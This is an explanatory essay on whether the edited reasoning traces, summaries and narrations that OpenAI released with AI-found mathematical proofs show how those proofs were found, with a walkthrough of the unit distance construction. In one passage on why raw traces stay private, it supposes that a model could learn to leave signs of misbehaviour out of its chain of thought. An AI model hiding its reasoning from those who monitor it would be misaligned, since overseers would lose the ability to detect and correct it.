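# Do the reasoning traces released with AI mathematical results show how the results were found?

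## What is released with an AI proof, and what it is said to show

A reasoning trace is a text that its publisher presents as a record of an AI model's reasoning on a problem. Some AI companies now release one alongside a new mathematical proof, and readers take the two together as an account of how the proof was found. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) published both for the unit distance problem, a geometry question that had been open for 80 years.

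The problem asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie at distance exactly 1. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* gives the example of nine points, which form eight such pairs when placed in a row and twelve in a three-by-three grid. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who posed the problem in 1946, found a finer grid with slightly more pairs, n^(1 + C/log log n) for a constant C, and conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. If he was right, the maximum number of pairs would grow barely faster than the number of points, because C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for some fixed δ greater than zero and infinitely many n.

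The announcement links to three documents. OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* contains a version of the proof that people edited for readers, the prompt, and the model's final response word for word. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by nine mathematicians from outside the company, contains a shorter proof and a personal comment from each of them. The third document is the trace, which OpenAI describes as an abridged version of the model's chain of thought.

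OpenAI also said that the model was a general-purpose one, with no special training for mathematics. According to the company, it had not aimed the model at this problem in particular or built scaffolding around it, meaning software that steers a model through a search for proof strategies. It said the model produced the proof while being tested on a collection of Erdős problems. OpenAI also said this was the first time an AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a field of mathematics.

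### The chain of thought and the final answer

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. A reasoning model is a language model that generates working text, usually called the chain of thought, before it gives its answer. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, explains that the model uses these extra tokens to break down the request and consider several approaches, and that it may need from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) links the chain of thought to large gains on hard mathematics, which come from generating and comparing several answers before settling on one.

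A chain of thought is text that the model outputs, like its answer, though the name suggests thinking. In *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), John Pavlus describes chains of thought as streams of synthetic text and treats the question of what models are doing when they produce them as scientifically unsettled.

For a proof, the chain of thought and the final answer look very different. Scientific American reported that the model generated hundreds of pages on the unit distance problem. Its final response fills about three. Like a terse research paper, the response begins with the standard argument that the proof will use and continues to the conclusion without showing any abandoned attempts. A reader with only those three pages could verify the theorem but would learn almost nothing about how the model searched for the proof.

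Outsiders rarely see the raw trace, which is the complete, unedited text that the model generated before its final answer. OpenAI's developer guide says that the company does not expose raw reasoning tokens to customers and offers summaries instead. According to Scientific American, no outside expert had seen the original output on the unit distance problem, only an edited version of the train of thought. Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* said that OpenAI had not released the model's original output. That is true of the chain of thought, but OpenAI did print the final response verbatim.

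### Correctness and discovery

The theorem's truth does not depend on the released trace. Mathematicians check a proof by reading it, and a trace cannot repair a gap in the proof. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt, a specialist in algebraic and arithmetic geometry, to check the argument, and he recalls in the remarks of Alon and colleagues that he soon convinced himself it was correct. The nine mathematicians then wrote their own simpler version. The model had proved only that some exponent above 1 works. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, by one of the nine, Sawin (2026), shows that the exponent can be 1.014.

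*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, makes a similar distinction. A checked proof establishes a formal result under stated assumptions. Whether the result is new, whether it matters and how much people contributed to it each need their own evidence.

Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery from the context of justification. Reichenbach (1938), in *Experience and Prediction*, illustrated the difference with a mathematician, who finds a theorem in one way and presents it to the public in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* notes that most later writers use the terms simply for conceiving an idea and validating it, and that Reichenbach's own view was more complicated. He held that philosophers study a "rational reconstruction" of thinking, a logical substitute that fills in steps the real thinker skipped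 or took in another order. He thought this was legitimate to study, as long as nobody mistook it for a description of the actual thinking. Readers can easily make that mistake with an edited trace, because the publisher offers it as part of the context of discovery, though editing may have turned it into a reconstruction.

### The discovery claims

A discovery claim is a statement about how a person or a model found a result. Companies and commentators tend to treat several of these claims as one, though one can be true while another is false.

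OpenAI writes in its statement on AI use that the solution came about in a "completely automated fashion". The model received a problem statement written by an AI, and an AI pipeline graded its output. People at the company examined the solution carefully only after the pipeline had reported high confidence in it. But people chose the collection of problems beforehand and rewrote the proof afterwards, so the claim covers only the steps in between.

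A very small intervention there could matter a great deal. In the remarks by Alon and colleagues, Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, imagines the shortest series of hints that would lead an expert to the proof. The first hint is to look for a counterexample. That is close to a single bit of information, but Gowers had thought a little about the problem and it had never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. A person who gave the model that hint could fairly claim some of the credit. The prompt that OpenAI printed is a neutral request for a proof or a disproof, so it does not contain the hint. Hints also matter for judging capability, because a model that needs them is a tool for experts, while one that doesn't can work through a long list of problems unattended. Litt observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics so far has come from working through many problems in this way.

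Other projects describe a larger human share. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), on AI-guided proofs in Banach space theory, a branch of analysis, says that a model searched for proofs and that people chose the problems and checked, repaired and explained the proofs. It also argues that the value of a verified theorem should not depend on how anyone reached it, but that researchers must still be open about the process. Its particular concern is that early-career researchers, who have few results to their name, may lose recognition by disclosing that an AI helped. Such recognition matters because jobs and prizes depend partly on who had the idea.

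Alon and colleagues state in a footnote that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and that people then refined the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The phrase can mean that one prompt led to one answer without further conversation. It can also suggest that the first attempt succeeded, which is a much stronger claim. Neither the announcement nor the statement on AI use gives the number of runs that preceded the successful one. After verifying the proof, OpenAI did measure how often its models solve the problem with different amounts of computation. Melanie Matchett Wood, also among the nine, points out that the result does not show all the times an AI announced a proof and was wrong. One successful trace does not show how reliable a model is, since it could come from a model that solves the problem in half its attempts or from one that solves it once in a thousand.

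Mathematicians who hope to learn the method most want to know how the key idea was reached. The finished proof shows that a construction from algebraic number theory works, but gives little idea of why anyone would have tried it. Jacob Tsimerman, who had looked for a counterexample himself and made no progress, warns in the companion paper that it is always tempting to call a completed proof obvious.

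How a model found a result also bears on what it is capable of. Before he had seen the solution, Gowers could imagine a computer finding a counterexample without deep insight, by trying many things and getting lucky, though he does not assert that this happened. Arul Shankar, who had read the abridged trace, saw in it some combination of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a leaning towards constructions. His reading depends on the trace being faithful, meaning that the steps and reasons stated in it are the ones that led the model to its answer. Gowers allows that a lot of additional "actual thought" might lie behind each step of what the model presents as its chain of thought.

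Claims that an AI result is independent of earlier work call for some caution. In 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to Smithsonian magazine, the model had located solutions that were already in the literature, and Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed those problems as open, called the claim a "dramatic misrepresentation". Nobody has made that objection to the unit distance proof, but Wood makes the narrower complaint that it did not properly cite earlier papers in which she found closely related ideas. With a human author, she writes, colleagues would take the missing citations to mean that the author had not known those papers and had come up with the ideas independently. A model is in some sense familiar with all of the literature, so missing citations don't show whether it came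 up with the ideas independently.

Victor Wang thinks, based on the trace, that the model used work by the mathematicians Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, and he asks whether they had any such use in mind when they wrote it. Their credit depends on the answer, and so does the estimate of what the model can do, because retrieving a method, adapting it and inventing it are different abilities. A pointer to the papers the method came from would also help readers who want to learn it.

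**Effort** means the computation, parallel runs and time that a result took. Smithsonian magazine quotes Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist and historian of computing, complaining that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about its methods, human-written prompts, training data or computing resources. This is too harsh about the prompt, which the proof document prints in full. But the text of the announcement gives no figure for the computing resources used in the successful run and does not describe the training data.

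A prompt alone can show a good deal about effort. OpenAI released the prompt for its proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks from the 1970s. The prompt told the model to use up to 64 agents in parallel and to spend at least eight hours before giving up, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. This was also a single prompt, so describing both results as "solved from one prompt" would hide a large difference in how the work was organised. Effort has little to do with who deserves credit for an idea, but it determines whether a university department could afford to use the same method.

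### How much a trace supports a claim

A trace may fit a discovery claim perfectly and still be poor evidence for it, because it may fit the opposite claim nearly as well. The likelihood ratio measures this. It takes the probability of seeing this trace if the claim is true and divides it by the probability of seeing the same trace if the claim is false:

likelihood ratio = P(trace, if the claim is true) ÷ P(trace, if the claim is false)

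The ratio connects to belief through odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The rule, which Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) derives, is a multiplication:

odds after seeing the trace = odds before × likelihood ratio

Two examples with invented numbers show how it works. Suppose a reader starts with odds of 1 to 1 that a model reached its key idea by the route its trace describes.

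In the first example, the trace is a smooth narrative that leads up to the key idea. The reader gives a 0.9 probability to seeing a text like this if the claim is true, and 0.6 if it is false, because an editor who knew the answer could easily have produced one too. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, so the odds move from even to 1.5 to 1, and the reader's probability that the claim is true rises only slightly, from 50% to 60%.

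In the second case, the trace includes an odd and unnecessary choice, made for a reason stated long before the answer appears, and the final proof contains the same choice. Many true records would contain nothing so specific, so the probability of such a trace is only 0.5 if the claim is true. A person or a model making up a route afterwards would seldom think to include such a choice, so the reader puts the probability at 0.02 if the claim is false. The ratio is 25, and the reader ends at odds of 25 to 1 that the claim is true, or about 96%. The second trace is less likely than the first if the claim is true, but it is much better evidence because it would be very unlikely if the claim were false.

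Readers who start from a different probability can still use the same ratio. Someone who starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, would end at about 27% after seeing the smooth narrative and about 86% after seeing the odd choice.

The ratio has to be assessed separately for each claim, because a single trace can be strong evidence for one and useless for another. A trace from a successful run would look much the same whether that run was the first or the five-hundredth, so its ratio for a claim about the number of attempts is close to 1, however detailed the text is. A hint in the prompt might leave little sign in the working text that follows, so the printed prompt supports OpenAI's claim of autonomy more than the trace does.

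A company chooses which traces to publish and may cut parts of them first. If it would have published an equally impressive text however the model had found the proof, the text is about as likely either way and so is little evidence of how the proof was found. To estimate even roughly how strong the evidence is, a reader has to know who prepared the text, what they prepared it from, and what they left out.

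## Finding out what kind of document the trace is

Between May and October 2026, OpenAI published texts about its models' mathematical reasoning that it described as an abridged chain of thought, a rewritten chain of thought, a narration and a set of summaries. The first two descriptions refer to the same document. None of these texts is a raw trace. Every stage of editing removes some evidence about how the model worked, and readers cannot recover it from the edited text alone.

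### From raw trace to summary

A raw trace on a hard problem is usually long and repetitive. It contains failed attempts, doubts and repeated calculations in the order the model generated them. If the model could use tools, a complete record also includes its tool calls (requests to outside programs such as a search engine) and their results.

Someone who shortens a raw trace will probably cut failed attempts first, because most readers want the path that worked. This makes the search look more direct than it was. If a model tried forty constructions and an editor kept five, readers would think the model had a good sense of where to look, when the raw trace might show that it was working down a list. Readers need the failed attempts to judge a model's intuition.

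Tool calls help show whether the model found a method independently. A search that returned a paper containing the key method might take up one line of a raw trace, and if an editor deletes that line, nobody can tell from the text whether the model looked the method up. The order of the steps helps show what led to what. If the model had an idea first and found a reason for it later, an editor who moves the reason forward makes it look like the source of the idea. Abridging a trace also removes a rough measure of effort, the length of the raw text. Even small signs of hesitation are useful evidence, since "this will probably fail, but try it" indicates a guess rather than the plan suggested by "next, consider".

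Rewording can also add reasons that were not in the raw trace. A raw trace may jump from one idea to another with no stated reason. A rewriter, who normally knows the finished proof, may add a linking phrase to make the passage readable, and readers will take that phrase for the model's own reason. A rewritten trace can therefore be unfaithful because the raw trace was wrong about what led the model to the answer, or because the rewriter misstated what the model wrote.

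A reasoning summary reduces all this to a short description. It may mention that the model tried several approaches before finding the right one, but a reader cannot check this because the summary leaves out the approaches themselves. Summaries also tend to omit the odd and unnecessary details that make the best evidence, so even an accurate summary is usually weak evidence of how the model found the result.

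On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced results on ten long-standing problems in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. With each solution it released a further kind of document, "a model's narration of its thinking process". People had prepared the manuscripts with help from the same model that found the arguments. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes a description of the narration as a text in which the model "reconstructs how the proof came together", and notes that it draws on reasoning traces that OpenAI did not publish. The narration is therefore an after-the-fact account by an author with access to the record. It could be very accurate, but it was written with the outcome already known, and only OpenAI has the raw text that would show whether this affected the account.

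The August release also shows that readers can learn little about effort from a narration of how the ideas came together. OpenAI wrote that the tokens needed to find solutions to "these problems" would cost roughly $2,000 at its public prices. That reads most naturally as a total for all ten, but Willison took it to mean less than $2,000 for each. The readings differ by a factor of up to ten, and the narration does not help to choose between them.

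Willison's main complaint was that OpenAI had not released its prompts. A few days earlier, Anthropic had described using its model Claude to find cryptographic weaknesses, and Willison quotes one of the prompts from that work: "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit". The word "again" suggests that a person had already given the model this instruction. This is evidence of human steering that a summary of the model's reasoning could easily omit.

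### The unit distance documents

OpenAI describes its trace for the unit distance problem in three ways. In its announcement, it calls the trace an abridged version of the chain of thought. The document is titled *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, and its abstract uses the phrase "rewritten summary". An abridgement leaves out some of the original and keeps the rest as it was, while a rewriting changes the wording. A summary may do both and also rearrange the material. The title and abstract are more specific than the announcement, so it is safest to assume that any given sentence may not be the model's own. The abstract does not identify the rewriter, which could have been a person, a model or both, and it does not give the length of the original.

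The text is about 423,000 characters, or more than a hundred pages, which is very long for a summary. It also seems to retain some of the original's untidiness. The idea of adding isolated points to a known arrangement appears twice in the opening pages and is rejected both times for much the same reason. An editor who wanted a smooth story would probably have merged the two passages, so the repetition is modest evidence that the rewriter kept the general order of the search.

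The exact wording is harder to trust. In their introduction, Alon and colleagues quote a passage that ends "Number fields deserve a closer look", and they compare its insight to an earlier remark by Alon about the links between discrete geometry and number theory. The model may have written that sentence, or a rewriter who knew that the proof would depend on number fields could have added it as a transition. Credit for noticing the connection at that point depends on which of them wrote it.

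The proof has its own editing history, which OpenAI sets out in its statement on AI use:

1. After the automated grading, OpenAI carried out what it calls "preliminary AI-assisted verification and rewriting".
2. OpenAI sent the resulting draft to outside mathematicians, who confirmed that the proof was correct and began to simplify and strengthen it.
3. People edited the exposition that OpenAI published. They added references and explanations and reorganised the proofs.

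The outside mathematicians therefore worked from a version that someone had already rewritten. This is consistent with the footnote about Codex, in which Alon and colleagues explain that "AI proof" always refers to the refined file. That file is presumably the draft OpenAI describes, though the connection isn't explicit in either document.

So when Shankar calls the proof "quite well written up", some of the praise may belong to Codex and the people who used it. Wood's objection to missing citations may apply more to the draft than to the published paper. There, OpenAI identifies the construction of the number fields as a special case of a method by Hajir and Maire, but the model's final response uses the construction without naming either of them. A reader who took the edited paper for the model's own work would wrongly conclude that the model had acknowledged the source of its method.

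The final response is the most likely of these texts to be unedited. OpenAI says it reproduced the response as it stood before any grading or rewriting, and small errors in the text support this. Several sets are missing their curly brackets, and some formulas contain stray commas. Copying between formatting systems often causes errors like these, and an editor would have corrected them, as the edited sections of the same paper show. The response supports the claim that the model wrote a complete proof, but it contains no record of how the model searched for it.

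The nine mathematicians seem to have learned about the search from the same text as everyone else. The passage they quote from the chain of thought matches the released document word for word, apart from marked cuts. Shankar observes that a significant majority of the model's thoughts went into looking for a counterexample, and that the model went through ideas quickly until it reached the crucial one, which it then developed methodically. Abridgement can change both the proportion of the text given to each idea and the apparent pace. If the rewriter reduced each failed idea to a paragraph and kept the successful one in full, almost any raw trace would show this pattern. Shankar may still be right about the model, but confirming that would require the raw trace.

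### The release of 6 October 2026

In October, OpenAI released far more mathematics but far less of the reasoning behind each result. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the 722 manuscripts form 372 families of related papers. A family may contain a main result together with its consequences or alternative proofs. The manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems.

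OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* lists what the company published about the origins of the results: ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computation used, and statistics on the number of problems attempted. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service. The ten summaries cover 2.7% of the 372 families. The announcement gives no criterion for choosing those ten, so readers cannot assume they show how the model usually works.

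*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviewed the release four days later. It reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the problems as fully solved and claims special cases of another 27%. A complete Lean formalization exists for 42%. OpenAI had by then withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer consider normal for mathematics at this level.

They object that OpenAI "spuriously" calls the ten documents reasoning traces, when each is a compressed summary of the model's attempts at a problem. The objection to the label is fair, because many readers will expect a trace to be a log of what happened. OpenAI does call them "summaries" in its announcement, but the distinction is easily lost in retelling. Engadget, for example, reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that the release included "the model's reasoning".

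By a rough calculation, these summaries must leave out a lot. Leech and colleagues estimate that three hours of ChatGPT Pro corresponds to between 1 million and 20 million tokens. At about four characters per token, even the lowest figure is around 4 million characters, nine times the length of the unit distance trace. Nobody could read the raw text for all 372 families, but a mathematician with a particular interest could search the text produced for one family.

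Leech and colleagues write that OpenAI published the prompts for the same ten results, while Engadget reports that OpenAI published none. The list in OpenAI's announcement does not include prompts. In either case, at least 362 families have neither a published prompt nor a reasoning summary.

According to Engadget, OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Without the missing prompts, outsiders cannot see whether OpenAI suggested a method, pointed to a relevant paper or told the model which answer to expect. Free Press Journal names two exceptions to the standard procedure: the work on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, whose write-up people edited for readability, and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for a special class of abelian varieties, which are objects in algebraic geometry. Readers can learn little from OpenAI's averages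 about how those two results came about.

### What the advisory group asked for

A week before the October release, an independent group of experts set out what companies should disclose. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, surveyed mathematicians after OpenAI announced, without giving details, that it had many results. The group received more than 600 replies.

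AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers cannot use. Its recommendations are for companies that run such tests anyway, and apply to results that nobody yet understands. If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, the group wants that person to follow the usual route of a preprint, peer review and talks.

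For each result that nobody yet understands, the group asks companies to publish the model's name, the prompts, "a (summarized) chain of thought", the time taken and the estimated cost. It also asks them to document how they came to use AI on that problem. If a company releases many results at once, the group wants it to add how it chose the problems and how many others of similar difficulty its models failed to solve. The October release met some of these requests more fully than others.

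| What AGMAI recommends | What OpenAI released on 6 October |
|---|---|
| The name of the model | "Internal frontier model", with no name |
| The prompts for each result | For ten results, according to Leech and colleagues; none, according to Engadget |
| A chain of thought for each result, which may be a summary | Summaries for 10 of 372 families |
| Time taken and estimated cost | Estimates in terms of ChatGPT Pro use, averaging about three hours |
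| The number of comparable problems that the models failed to solve | Statistics on the number of problems attempted |
| A scholarly repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own GitHub repository; the company says it is exploring alternatives |
| Formalization as far as possible | Complete for 42% of the problems |

Engadget also wrongly said that the advisory group had confirmed the results. As Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reported, the group stressed that its participation did not validate the results and that mathematicians still had to examine them.

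AGMAI puts "summarized" in brackets, so a company can meet the recommendation without showing anyone the raw trace. The company may also write the summary itself, or have its model write it. The group does not ask who wrote the summary, how much it leaves out, or whether anyone compared it with the original. This is a reasonable concession for the group's main purpose, which is to help people understand the mathematics, because a clear account of the main ideas may help them more than a million tokens of working. But it makes a discovery claim harder to check, because the company that makes the claim also controls the only text that could contradict it.

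AGMAI asks companies to clean up their papers before release by adding citations and writing in a conventional style. It also "strongly" encourages them to release the first outputs from before the cleaning, so that readers can see what the editors changed. OpenAI made this comparison possible for the unit distance proof by printing the final response. But AGMAI's example is the model's initial outputs, so a company could satisfy the request with unpolished proofs while keeping every chain of thought private.

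Even a short trace can preserve the evidence for a particular claim if its editors keep it. *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like* describes a 9,574-word abridged chain of thought for a chemistry discovery by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and chemists at the company molecule.one. The abridged trace marks when and how the chemists guided the model. Readers can see where the chemists intervened, though they still have to trust that the marks are complete. A mathematical summary could mark hints, tool calls and restarts in the same way without adding much length.

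### Releases after the recommendations

On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, a geometric problem about rotating a needle in as little space as possible, in any number of dimensions. It also announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which would have limited how fast algorithms can solve certain problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company released the AI's output for both so that experts could begin to work out what the results meant. This output may be only the proofs. If so, it is the kind of unpolished material that AGMAI encourages, but it shows little of how the AI found them.

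OpenAI announced a third result on the same day but withheld the proof. The company says that its model proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with the 1,147-page proof and wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it. Until then, outsiders can't check the theorem or any claim about how the model found it.

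OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, raised another problem. OpenAI published a paper together with a formalization in Lean, but the Hindustan Times reports that a team led by Anders Hansen, of the University of Cambridge, found that the two do not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI has replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If they did, a trace of one would be no evidence of how the other was found. A reader therefore has to know which proof a trace belongs to before using it.

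### Why companies keep raw traces private

The most obvious reason to withhold raw traces is commercial. A company can train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Raw traces are especially useful because they contain the working as well as the answer. They may also reveal how a developer trained its model or organised a search. The usual reply is that distillation needs a great many examples, so publishing a few traces of famous proofs would be of little help to a competitor. This argument is more convincing for one landmark result than for 372 families at once.

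Companies' second reason is safety. A chain of thought can contain material that a company would filter out of an answer. Developers also read chains of thought to look for signs of misbehaviour, and if they expected to publish the text, they might train the model to make it presentable. The model could then learn to leave out those signs. The first concern is weak in mathematics, since a failed attempt at a geometry problem is unlikely to endanger anyone. The second applies to any subject if publication becomes routine, but much less to an occasional release that the company decides on after the model has finished.

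Companies can also argue that raw traces are unreadable, which is a reasonable objection for traces of a million tokens or more. But it only justifies publishing a summary alongside the raw trace. Most readers would use the summary, and the few who doubted it could search the raw trace.

None of these reasons rules out showing raw traces to a few outsiders under agreed conditions, and OpenAI has already done this. Epoch AI's *Beyond benchmark scores* reports that OpenAI shared 29 raw, unsummarised traces from its model o3-mini-high working on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematical problems. Fourteen mathematicians analysed them. A similar panel could compare the raw trace of a new proof with the version meant for the public. Its members could count the failed attempts that the editors had removed, look for missing tool calls, and check whether each stated reason appeared in the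 original. They could publish those findings without releasing the raw text.

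## Reading the trace against the finished proof

Outsiders can compare the unit distance trace with the proof, though not with the raw text. If the model found the proof as the trace describes, the ideas in the trace should lead to the ideas in the proof, including the stranger ones. Checking this takes some mathematics, starting with Erdős's grid.

### The grid as a set of complex numbers

A grid point with whole-number coordinates (a, b) can be written as the complex number a + bi, called a Gaussian integer, where i is the square root of −1. The difference between two grid points is another Gaussian integer, w = c + di, and the distance between them is √(c² + d²). Multiplying w by its conjugate, w̄ = c − di, gives c² + d², the square of that distance. *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (What's new, 2026), a post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog, therefore writes the condition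 that two points lie at distance 1 as w·w̄ = 1.

In an ordinary grid, only the four differences that are one step right, left, up or down satisfy that equation. Erdős looked for a number m that can be written as a sum of two squares in many ways. Many differences then have length √m, and shrinking the grid by a factor of √m gives them length 1.

The number m = 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Allowing for signs and order, this gives 16 differences of length √65. They come from the factorisations 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i) in the Gaussian integers. Choosing one factor from each pair gives four products, such as (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i, and multiplying each by 1, −1, i or −i gives all 16.

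Each new prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 adds another pair of factors and doubles the number of differences, so t such primes give 4 × 2^t differences. But the grid has to be wide enough to contain differences of length √m, so the number of points n must be at least roughly m, and adding a prime p multiplies m by p. The primes keep getting larger, so each doubling requires a larger increase in n than the one before. With the best choice of primes, each point has about n^(log 2/log log n) neighbours at distance 1, and that exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Repeating a small prime doesn't help much, because m = 5^k gives only 4(k + 1) differences.

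### Fields of growing degree

The model's proof gets more choices out of the same primes by moving to larger number systems called number fields. Adding roots of polynomial equations, such as i or √2, to the ordinary fractions gives a number field. Its degree is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its elements. Adding i alone gives a field of degree 2, since each element is x + yi for two fractions x and y. In a field of degree d, an ordinary prime can have up to d different prime factors, and if it has exactly d, mathematicians say it splits completely.

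Alon and colleagues use the prime 101 in their version of the proof. In the Gaussian integers, 101 has one pair of conjugate factors, so there are two ways to choose a factor. Adding i and the square roots of 5, 13, 17, 21 and 33 to the rational numbers gives a field of degree 64. There, 101 splits completely into 32 conjugate pairs, and there are 2^32 ways, more than four billion, to choose one factor from each pair. The larger fields built on top of this one give even more choices.

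The argument in the model's final response, which OpenAI prints in its proof paper, turns such choices into points in the plane:

1. Take t ordinary primes that split completely in a field K of degree 2f. Each has f conjugate pairs of factors, so there are 2^(tf) ways to choose one factor from every pair.
2. Turn these combinations into numbers. In most large fields the prime factors are ideals, which are sets that stand in for missing prime numbers, and a combination of ideals may not correspond to any single number. Ideals fall into classes, and the number of classes is the class number h. The ratio of two ideals in the same class does correspond to a number, α. By the pigeonhole principle, some class contains at least 2^(tf)/h of the combinations, and the proof compares each of these with one fixed member of that class.
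3. Divide each α by its conjugate. The two have the same length, so the result u has length 1. For example, (2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5.
4. Write every element of K as a list of f complex numbers. This is possible because a symbol such as √2 can stand for either 1.414… or −1.414…, and each consistent way of reading the symbols, called an embedding, gives a different complex number. The proof uses CM fields, in which u has length 1 in every embedding.
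5. Collect the elements with a fixed denominator whose f coordinates all lie inside a disc of radius R, shifting the whole collection if necessary. Adding u moves each coordinate by exactly 1, so if R is large enough, enough of the points stay inside.
6. Keep only the first coordinate, which is a point in the plane. No two elements land on the same point, because a nonzero element cannot become zero in any embedding. Each u is now a step of length 1 in the plane.

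If the class number is at most H^f for some fixed H, there are at least e^(γf) steps, where γ = t log 2 − log H. After allowing for steps that leave the discs, each point has on average at least e^(γf/2) neighbours at distance 1. The number of points n is at most e^(Bf) for another constant B, so the average is at least n^(γ/(2B)). The exponent stays fixed as n grows, whereas the grid's exponent shrinks. This disproves the conjecture as long as γ is positive, which requires enough primes for 2^t to exceed H.

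The proof also needs infinitely many such fields in which the same primes split completely and H stays the same. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in 1964 how to build infinite towers of fields with a bounded root discriminant, a measure of how thinly a field's integers are spread. That bound keeps H fixed. The symmetries of a tower form a group, and the tower must be infinite if the group has d generators and at most d²/4 relations (equations between the generators). Each prime that must split adds relations. The model chose about d²/100 primes, which is few enough to keep the tower infinite and, for large d, enough to make 2^t greater than H.

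The resulting improvement can be tiny. The example in Alon and colleagues, which uses 101 as the only splitting prime, gives an exponent of about 1 + 6.24 × 10^−38. That still disproves Erdős's conjecture, which rules out every fixed exponent above 1.

### The route in the trace

The trace that OpenAI released begins with Erdős's grid and goes on to simple attempts to improve it. One attempt takes d unit vectors in general directions and uses the sum of every subset as a point. Three vectors give a flattened cube with 8 points and 12 pairs at distance 1. In general there are 2^d points, each with d neighbours at distance 1, which is far fewer neighbours than in the grid. Corners of regular polygons do little better. Geometry over finite fields, where arithmetic wraps around like hours on a clock, gives many more pairs, about n^(3/2) for n points, but the construction doesn't carry over to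 the real plane.

The model also tries to prove the conjecture, using tools from incidence geometry, Fourier analysis and the theory of rigid frameworks. As Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* explains, Erdős's upper bound grew much faster than his best construction, and the best bound known today, n^(4/3), still leaves a wide gap. None of the model's attempts closes it, but the bound is a useful check, since any construction that appears to give more than n^(4/3) pairs must contain a mistake.

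The model tries a few number fields on pages 2 and 3 without success, and begins working on them seriously on page 6. By then it has noted that any extreme arrangement could be given algebraic coordinates, perhaps of enormous degree, and it suggests that this degree might be a source of counterexamples. The trace then says that number fields "deserve a closer look", though the rewriter may have chosen those words.

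The longest dead end in the first half of the trace comes from an idea that the model first tries on page 3, which is to look for number fields with many units of length 1 in one embedding. A unit is an integer of the field whose inverse is also an integer of the field, so using units would avoid denominators. A rough count suggests that they would easily beat Erdős's bound, and on page 24 the model writes, "Where is the catch?" The catch is that the units also have to be small in all the other embeddings, and the model can't show that enough of them are. It returns to the plan several times, and by page 35 it describes the plan as at best a conditional result.

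The idea that finally worked appears three times in the trace. On page 8 the model considers a single prime, such as 2, that splits completely in a field of high degree. It finds that this would give far more pairs than the known upper bound allows, and concludes that the size of the numbers involved must offset the gain in some way it has not accounted for. On page 28 it raises what it calls "a dangerous thought", that a fixed prime might split completely in fields of unlimited degree. It estimates the sizes again and concludes that the gain is too small.

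The attempt on page 39 differs from the earlier ones in two ways. The model first uses the fact that in a CM field α divided by its conjugate has length 1 in every embedding, so the size of α no longer matters. It then assumes "optimistically" that the required fields exist and works out what would follow. This time it finds that a larger prime would give a smaller exponent, which need not conflict with the n^(4/3) bound. The model develops most of the proof over the next thirteen pages.

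| Step in the proof | Where it appears in the trace |
|---|---|
| Number fields replace the Gaussian integers | Pages 2 and 3, tried briefly; page 6, taken up in earnest |
| A fixed prime splits completely in fields of growing degree | Pages 8 and 28, set aside both times; page 39, kept |
| Length 1 in every embedding removes the cost of large numbers | Page 39 |
| Averaging over shifted collections of points | Pages 41 and 42 |
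| Comparing ideals within one class | Page 43 as a sketch; page 49 in nearly its final form |
| Adding i to a tower of real fields | Page 46 |
| Limiting the number of points by how closely they can pack | Pages 51 and 52 |

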